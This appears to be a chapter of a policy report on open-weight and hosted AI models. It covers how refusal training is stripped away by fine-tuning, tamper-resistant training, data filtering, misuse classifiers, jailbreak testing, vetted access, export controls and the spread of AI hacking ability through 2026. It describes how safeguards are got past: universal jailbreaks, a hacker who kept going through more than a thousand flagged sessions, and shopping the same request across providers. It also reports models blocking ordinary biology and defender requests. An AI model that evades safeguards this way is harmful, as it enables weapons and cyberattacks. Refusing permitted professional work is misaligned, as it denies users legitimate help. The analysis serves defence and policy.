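*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considered a more capable model and a better-funded attacker. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger version, which has about 120 billion parameters, to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not afford to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities.

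The experiment also shows that refusals can hide much of what a model is able to do. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon because it declined them all. After retraining, which also included biology data and practice at searching the web, it scored above the approximate level of human experts. It still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where refusals had never been the obstacle.

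Few people need to repeat this work, because others publish the results. Casper and colleagues write that people have adapted thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and link to listings on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The number of distinct models is probably much smaller, since one original can have many altered versions. Not every version is meant for crime. Wallace and colleagues list one that the search company Perplexity made from DeepSeek's R1 to remove Chinese political censorship. But according to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

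Refusal training in an open-weight model stops people who ask a harmful question on impulse and would not look for a version with the refusals removed. It does very little against anyone prepared to spend a few minutes searching for one.

### Tamper-resistant training after 2024

In 2024 tamper-resistant training looked like a possible answer. The best-known method from that year, TAR, simulates attacks during training, as described above. Researchers measure resistance in training steps, each one an update to the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples. The inventors of such defences often reported that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful retraining. Hossain and colleagues recount that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

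The two sets of results differ mainly because of who chose the attack. A team testing its own defence tends to use the attacks it designed the defence to stop, but a real attacker can change the settings until something works. Hossain and colleagues' searches imitate this trial and error.

In tests, TAR lowered the worst score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Few developers would accept this loss of ability for such a small gain in protection.

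The team also applied each of seven defences, including its own implementation of TAR, to three models. None of the 21 resulting models withstood the full range of attacks while staying useful. Two of the defences lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, about what guessing would achieve, and the models still gave harmful answers after retraining.

The defences did better against much lighter retraining, limited to 64 steps with a small share of harmful examples. After the researchers tuned one defence for this weaker attack, it reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Tamper-resistant training may therefore help companies that accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. It does not yet stop a persistent attacker, and the UK AI Security Institute wrote in 2025 that people could undo current methods in minutes with dozens of examples.

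### Leaving dangerous biology out

O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested filtering by training several models of identical design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on the full collection of text, about 550 billion tokens, and others on versions without documents on dual-use biology.

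The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list of specialised biological terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small AI classifier then read the rest and decided which to exclude. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that went into training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and excluded every document the word search had flagged, between 8% and 9% of the total.

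The team measured what the models had learned with the biology questions from WMDP, the public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. A model can do well on these questions without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this second version. Their performance in subjects other than biology showed no decline.

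The researchers then retrained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of scientific papers on the excluded topics, and the models still showed substantial resistance to learning the material. Defences added after training had failed within several hundred steps. The UK AI Security Institute's statement that filtering can be more than ten times as effective is based on this comparison. Retraining on ordinary text unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

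Retraining that costs ten times as much can still be cheap. Each retraining run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which even at $4 an hour per chip comes to about $136. Each run also used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. An attacker with thousands of dollars could retrain a model much more than the researchers did, so the experiment gives a lower limit on how much retraining the protection can withstand in models of this size. Larger models often learn more from the same text, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether those models would need stricter filtering.

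The test also measured only factual knowledge, so a model that passes it is not necessarily a good adviser on dangerous pathogens, though a model that fails would probably be a poor one.

OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. The company reused an earlier model's filters for hazardous material and cut several collections of biological text by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut. After they removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so halving those collections had made no substantial difference.

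These findings are compatible, because a model will probably still learn an idea that appears 50 times in its training data instead of 100, whereas O'Brien's team tried to remove every document on the topic. Casper and colleagues likewise suspect that success depends on the details of the filtering, but say that comparisons are difficult because developers rarely publish how much they removed. Readers therefore can't infer much about what a model has learned from a company's statement that it "filtered" the training data.

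O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They used an AI model to rewrite the dangerous papers with incorrect content and added the rewritten versions to the training data. This gave no clear advantage over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that even false papers made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

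### Why hacking is harder to filter

Dangerous biology depends partly on specific facts, such as which changes make a particular virus spread more easily. Relatively few documents contain these facts, and a model can write software or summarise contracts without having read those documents. Hacking depends much less on specialised material. To find a weakness in a program, a model has to read code, work out what it does, run it, and notice when it behaves in a way its author did not intend. Programmers need the same skills to fix ordinary bugs, and coding is one of the main reasons customers pay for AI models. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering training data can limit hacking at all.

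Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking by training it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. Its results on professional-level challenges improved only slightly, within the margin of error, and in simulated computer networks it completed nothing without hints. The model had never refused these tasks, so refusals had not been hiding any ability that training could release. Most of its failures came from poor time management, trouble using its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, rather than a lack of security knowledge. If these general weaknesses were holding it back, general improvements would make later models better at hacking, whether or not anyone intended it.

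By October 2026 this had happened at Moonshot AI. The company's new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Kimi K3 with a large amount of further training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot reported that the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses rose steadily during this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in its general training data and to security tasks among the model's many training exercises. It removed both before the release and kept the ordinary coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company wanted to avoid publishing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

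Moonshot measured the effect by giving models recently disclosed weaknesses in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. A model had three attempts to produce a working exploit for each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results for four models:

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
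|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the filtering | 90.5% |

Without filtering, the further training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that an outside index of hacking ability also rose, from 41% for Kimi K3 to 64% for the filtered model.

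Even the loss of 9.5 points is uncertain. All four percentages match scores of 7, 17, 18 and 19 on a test of 21 tasks. A larger test could give the same percentages, but if there were only 21 tasks, the loss amounts to two tasks, which could easily be chance.

Moonshot also left security material out of only the final stages of training. K3.1 Pro started from the weights of Kimi K3, which had already learned whatever its own training data contained about security. The comparison therefore does not show what would happen if a developer left this material out from the beginning. A model that had never read about hacking might do considerably worse, but it would still learn to program, and a strong programmer with access to a manual can learn a good deal about security.

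The two fields differ only in degree. Hacking also involves some specialised facts, such as how particular defences in an operating system work. Biology also involves general reasoning, which is why Anthropic found that distillation could pass on dangerous biological ability through exchanges that hardly mentioned biology. Filtering might therefore do less than the WMDP results suggest to stop a model from helping a novice work out why an experiment failed.

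### Facts supplied later

A filtered model can still use the knowledge it lacks if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models lacked the knowledge to answer from memory, but they performed well when the researchers included the relevant summary with the question. Most AI models can now search the web or read documents that a user provides, so someone who has the right papers can fill at least some of the gaps without retraining the model.

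O'Brien and colleagues point out that in such cases the model may add little, because the person could have used the search engine directly. This is true of a single fact in a single paper, but it is less convincing when the work involves finding thirty papers, seeing which contradict each other and applying the result to a particular problem. A capable model can do much of that for a person who would not know where to start.

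Circuit breaking partly covers this weakness. Models trained with it answered such questions poorly even when given the answer, and models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either alone. But every combination failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the missing text. Using the two defences together makes an attacker do more work, and removing the most dangerous papers from public databases would add to that work, but neither measure guarantees protection against someone who has the weights and the papers.

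### Costs for legitimate users

Filtering removes the same knowledge for everyone, so a virologist who downloads a filtered model gets a worse assistant in the subject where they need help. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, so their strictest filter also discarded many harmless documents. They found that general abilities did not suffer, but this is little evidence of how filtering affects users such as virologists. The main measure left out biology, and a separate measure of harmless biology covered school and college material but excluded virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the dangerous topics.

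The provider of a closed model can reduce this drawback. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without the dangerous material and connecting it to a database of that material only for users the provider trusts. A hospital running an open-weight model could also give it the missing papers, but so could an attacker who had them.

Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, especially old programs that nobody has checked for years. The filtering that weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to build exploits probably also made it less useful to these defenders. If the effect was as small as it appears, filtering has not hindered defenders or attackers much.

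### Filtering by one developer among many

A developer can filter the training data only for its own models. An attacker can still misuse any open-weight model that has the dangerous ability, which may be a competitor's model or an older one trained without filtering.

On Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's open-weight model solved more tasks than the filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro. The results suggest that without filtering, K3.1 Pro would have overtaken DeepSeek's model and given attackers something slightly better than they could already download. At least on this test, filtering met Moonshot's stated aim, but that standard depends on what competitors release. When another developer publishes a stronger hacking model, Moonshot can publish one just as strong without extending the frontier.

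Filtering therefore matters most when a developer is about to publish the first open-weight model with a particular dangerous ability, because until a competitor catches up, nobody can download that ability elsewhere. In biology, where thorough filtering seems to work best, a few leading developers could gain valuable time by agreeing to do it. They would have to agree before pretraining, since a developer that finds the danger only when testing the finished model would have to repeat much of the training.

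## Access controls and safeguards on hosted models

Data filtering affects every copy of a model, but it removes the same knowledge for every user. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can be more selective. It can check who is asking, read each request and response, review weeks of use, and close accounts. It can also tighten or relax these measures after release.

### What happens to a request

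Using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 requires a paid account, so Anthropic has payment details for its direct customers and builds up a history of how each account uses the model.

Classifiers check each request to Claude Fable and check the answer while the model writes it. If they flag a question about hacking or biology, a less capable model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, hacking questions go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and biology questions to Claude Opus 5. A customer whose harmless question is flagged still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

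Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days by default so that it can search for misuse that shows up only across several of them. If it finds any, it can close the account.

The model's refusal training is another safeguard, but it varies between versions. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. The classifiers are separate programs, so Anthropic can improve them without retraining the model.

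### How well classifiers stop questions about weapons

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Most jailbreaks work only on particular questions. A universal jailbreak works on most of the dangerous questions in a field, so it is much more useful to someone with a long project.

The most detailed public evidence concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's method, which starts with a "constitution", a set of rules defining harmful and acceptable content. The company generates artificial training examples from these rules and can generate new ones when the rules change. The original system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. It added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of customers' requests.

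A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that needs much less computation. Its first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the model already produces. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total suggests dangerous content. The system averages the score over a run of recent text so that a single alarming word does not trigger it. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

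If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025, recording its decisions without enforcing them. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe passed about 550 to the larger classifier, and the system would have refused five.

Anthropic also paid people to attack four versions of the system. The testers had eight questions about weapons, and a jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

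| System | Computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Customers' requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate classifiers for requests and answers** | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| **One classifier for the whole exchange** | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| **Small classifier, then a larger one** | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| **Probe, then a larger classifier** | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

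The clearest improvement is the lower cost. If the older system still added 23% to the cost of running a model, the newest would add less than 1%, so cost is no longer a good reason for a provider to go without classifiers.

The improvement in security is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% is also a little misleading, because Anthropic's later version of the older design already refused only 0.073%. These figures include correct refusals, so the share of harmless requests refused must be lower.

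In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, none of the paid testers found a jailbreak that made the newest system answer all eight questions. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort. A well-funded attacker would probably resemble those experts more than the average tester. Only one attempt in 198,000 succeeded, but once somebody shares a working jailbreak, other people can use it at the first attempt until the provider blocks it.

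Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two jailbreaks that had worked against the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without a jailbreak, 49% with one of them, and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may receive worse advice than the model could give. The difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that a better one could preserve more of the model's ability.

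### Broader filters for hacking and biology

Classifiers have a harder job with hacking, because so much of it is dual-use. Anthropic divides requests to Fable 5 into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. Anthropic intends to block all of these.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as writing exploits and penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Fable 5 blocks these too, because Anthropic cannot yet tell reliably which users are legitimate.
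- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as finding weaknesses that other models can already find. Anthropic expects many of these requests to go through, but still blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign uses**, such as fixing known faults and installing patches. Any blocks here are mistakes.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some low-risk requests as what it calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a jailbreak that moves the boundary slightly will usually get the attacker only something harmless. The margin for Fable 5 was larger than for any earlier model. Anthropic found that, with the classifiers on, Fable 5 performed about as well on hacking tasks as Opus 4.8, the model that answered in its place.

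Outside organisations, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, helped test these safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Within days of the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such disputes are hard to settle because AI companies have no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

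Anthropic set an even wider safety margin for biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about symptoms and laboratory results, rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

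A low refusal rate across all customers can hide the fact that a model refuses most requests from a small profession. If one request in 2,000 comes from a virologist and the classifier blocks all of those requests, they add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, but the model is useless to virologists. Providers could make such cases visible by publishing refusal rates for each profession.

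### Monitoring and bans

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss a crime that consists of many ordinary-looking steps. Monitoring across conversations is meant to catch such crimes, but it can also miss them because criminal and authorised hacking can look identical.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to help attack at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS obtained the hacker's working files from a computer used in the attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, but each time the hacker soon got the work done anyway. OALABS concluded that the hacker had little skill and that Claude supplied much of the technical work.

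This is a single case that came to light because the hacker was careless, and it does not show how many other attackers the providers stopped. Both models also predate the stricter hacking classifiers on Fable 5. However, Uren's explanation of the failure would still apply to newer models: nobody can separate legitimate security work from crime without knowing what the user intends. A provider can learn something about intent by checking who the user is and whether they have permission to test the target.

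Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. Some companies do not want a provider to keep their source code or medical records for 30 days. Anthropic is developing a system that stores the exchanges on the customer's own infrastructure and runs the automated checks there. Until that is ready, some eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without data retention.

Banning an account for misuse does little if the user can easily open another. Alibaba's distillation campaign, for example, soon resumed from other accounts after a ban. A large company can afford thousands of spare accounts more easily than a lone criminal can. A ban is much harder to evade if each account requires a verified passport, because the user cannot simply get another passport.

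### Vetted access for security work

Anthropic provides vetted access by offering the same weights under two names. Fable has the full safeguards, while Mythos has fewer and is open only to approved users. In June 2026, Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for protecting critical software. By November, individual security researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

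OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. The company expanded it partly because all the leading models were frequently refusing defenders' requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

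Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's description of Daybreak set out these levels of access:

| Level | Who can apply | What it allows | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic Defense** | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming weaknesses | Identity, account security |
| **Anthropic Red Team** | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Evidence of professional testing, background checks |
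| **Anthropic Specialized** | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Testing critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |
| **OpenAI Daybreak Blue** | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work | Identity, and a physical security key for individuals |
| **OpenAI Daybreak Red** | Organisations | Specialised hacking models and fewer refusals on the newest general ones | Separate approval, stronger verification |

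Approved users still face limits. Anthropic prohibits extortion, physical damage and mass destruction of data, among other things, at all three of its levels. OpenAI allows work only on systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test. Its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval beyond Daybreak Red.

Independent researchers lose the most under these rules. They can get help with defence, but neither company lets individuals apply for the levels meant for penetration testing and writing exploits. With Daybreak Blue, the standard safeguards also still apply to them on OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can apply for Anthropic's Red Team level only if it has been in business for at least a year and employs at least two testers with professional certificates,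 so a talented newcomer may not qualify.

Security companies face a separate limit on building products. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model directly, and OpenAI sends companies with outside customers to a partner programme. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but high demand has made Red Team reviews take longer.

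Biologists have similar programmes. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos with looser biology safeguards. OpenAI requires an organisational affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, so a scientist without an institution would struggle to qualify. OpenAI accepts this drawback because an institution has a reputation to protect and can supervise its staff. The requirement also means that established institutions get the strongest tools first.

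### Resold and stolen accounts

An identity check confirms who opened an account but not who is using it. An approved user can sell access, and a thief can take over the account. SenseTime and MiniMax obtained Claude's answers through resellers, which shows that a market for access exists.

Both companies therefore forbid customers to pass on their special access. They also try to make stolen credentials less useful. Software usually connects to a model with an API key, a secret code that works for anyone who has it. Anthropic requires Defense customers to replace these keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a thief can use one. From 15 December 2026, it will no longer accept long-lived keys from them. OpenAI makes individual Daybreak users register a physical security key, which is harder to copy over the internet than a password.

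None of these measures stops an approved employee from misusing their own account, although the records would help to identify them. The risk also grows with the number of approved users, because a criminal could bribe or trick any of them. Someone can also divide a project among several providers so that none of them sees enough of it to recognise its purpose.

### Government controls on access

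On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the order.

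The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. It therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

The government's reasons are less clear, because the letter gave no details of the security concern and most of the public account comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past the safeguards and used Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses. In one case the model also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses, and every model it tried could produce the demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in making the incident look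 minor, but outsiders with the report could check these results by running the same models.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming.

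Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI, and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. The order also shows that a government can stop people around the world from using a hosted model with a single letter. But anyone who already had the weights of Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic had found capable of the same demonstration, could keep using them.

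On 16 October 2026, China's government published draft export rules for 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas but not foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. By contrast, the American order restricted foreigners' use of a service even though the weights stayed with Anthropic.

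The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or scientific papers, so it would not affect weights such as Kimi K3's. It could matter more for future models, because open-source exports would still need a licence, though through a simplified procedure. Officials might then be able to stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model's weights. The commerce ministry says one of its aims is to prevent misuse, but it also expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

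### The problem of many providers

A person whom one provider refuses can ask another. Suppose that each of *n* providers independently blocks a dangerous request with probability 0.99. By the same arithmetic as for people who hold copies of a model, the chance that at least one answers is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Providers | Chance that at least one answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 18.2% |
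| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63.4% |

If even one provider has no safeguards, the attacker is certain to get an answer. The same is true if the attacker runs an open-weight model without safeguards at home. Raising the other 19 providers' chance of blocking the request from 99% to 99.9% would then make no difference.

Real providers are not fully independent. If they all used the same classifier, a request that one blocked would probably be blocked by the rest, so trying 20 providers would help an attacker little more than trying one. But a single jailbreak might then work on all of them.

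The number of answers an attacker needs also matters. If a project requires ten answers, and each has an independent 18.2% chance of getting through somewhere, the chance of obtaining all ten is about one in 25 million. This protection disappears if any provider lacks safeguards or if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, which works for every question. Providers therefore worry more about universal jailbreaks than narrow ones.

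Attempts can also be risky. Suppose that each blocked request has a 5% chance of leading a provider to identify the user and alert the authorities, who then stop the project. Someone who tries 20 providers in turn has about a 12% chance of getting an answer before this happens, compared with 18% without that risk. The chance that the authorities stop the project first is about 59%. The 5% is only an illustration, and the real figure could be far lower for someone with a false identity. A safeguard can therefore deter people even when it cannot stop every request, but an unprotected provider that keeps no records poses no such risk to the user.

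### The gap between protected and unprotected models

An unprotected model may also be less capable, so its answers may be less useful to an attacker. The value of a safeguard is therefore roughly how much more the best protected model would help an attacker, without its safeguards, than the best unprotected model does. Suppose an attacker would have a 30% chance of success using the protected model without its safeguards and a 20% chance using the unprotected one. Perfect safeguards would then lower the attacker's chance only from 30% to 20%, because the attacker could still use the unprotected model. If the unprotected model became equally capable, the safeguards would provide no benefit.

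Anthropic's proposed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks starts with how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The other three criteria are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others can discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, regardless of the other criteria.

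Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious weakness in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it at that time would have been serious, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. By this standard, the Amazon researchers' finding was minor, because people could get the same results from weaker models without a jailbreak.

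In hacking, the gap between downloadable and hosted models has become small at some levels of difficulty. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports on tests by the UK AI Security Institute. On a small simulated company network, Moonshot AI's downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi refused none of the tasks. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, and the networks had no active defenders, but an attacker facing a similar network would gain little from getting access to Mythos 5. On the institute's hardest network, both models failed where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded, so safeguards on OpenAI's models still protected a capability that attackers could not get from Kimi.

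Anthropic believes the gap is larger in biology. In August it judged that Fable 5 without safeguards could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find elsewhere. If so, blocking legitimate virologists may be justified for now. It would be hard to justify once an open-weight model could answer their questions equally well, because the block would hinder virologists while barely inconveniencing an attacker.

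Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware and some technical skill, so many criminals may keep using whichever hosted model is easiest, even when a downloadable one would do. But Uren thinks the hacker who attacked 14 companies could now do the same with a model running on a private computer. The providers would then have no sessions to monitor or account to ban.

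## How AI hacking ability went from restricted to downloadable in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and let only selected defenders use it. By the end of August, anyone with enough hardware could download a model that built exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview did. The period from April through the autumn is the best test so far of how much time a developer gains by restricting a dangerous capability and what defenders can do with that time.

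### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, its programme for these defenders. The company was more worried about the model's ability to exploit weaknesses than its skill at finding them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn a weakness into a working part of an attack and combine several such parts into a complete attack.

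Outside testers also found a large improvement. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and concluded that the model's ability to exploit weaknesses was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, although its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses for an attacker to find. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May an updated version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. The updated version also completed a second range, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

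Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in critical software. Users are safer only after a developer has written a fix and they have installed it, so Glasswing probably removed fewer weaknesses from people's computers than its partners found.

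### Three downloadable models

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, ten weeks after Anthropic's announcement. On long tasks it rivalled the hosted models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at about half the running cost, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). It was further behind at hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested this with ExploitBench, which is based on 41 known weaknesses in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each weakness, a model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can and earns partial credit for an incomplete one. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

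GLM-5.2's refusal training offered little protection even before anyone tampered with the model. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but accepted all ten exploit-building tasks, which did not mention a criminal purpose.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July. AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on The Last Ones. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The security company Irregular found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 during long attacks. But in Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model had no confirmed successes on the hardest set of challenges.

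Kimi K3 was weak at hacking for a model that did so well on general tests. The Decoder suggests that distillation could be the reason, because Moonshot AI may have trained the model mostly on Claude's answers about subjects such as general knowledge and programming. Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, on security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

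The practice worked well enough to worry Z.ai, which announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks. It also said its models had found more than 2,400 weaknesses, over 1,000 of them serious or critical, including some in the Linux kernel. Open source maintainers could ask Z.ai to scan their code with a model. The company published the weights later that month.

ExploitBench scores show how quickly the downloadable models improved:

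| Model | Weights published | ExploitBench score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-5.2** | June 2026 | 21.4% | CAISI |
| **Kimi K3** | July 2026 | 32.2% | AISI and CAISI |
| **GLM-5.3** | August 2026 | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| **Mythos Preview** | No | 57.2% | CAISI |
| **Mythos 5** | No | 78.0% | Z.ai |

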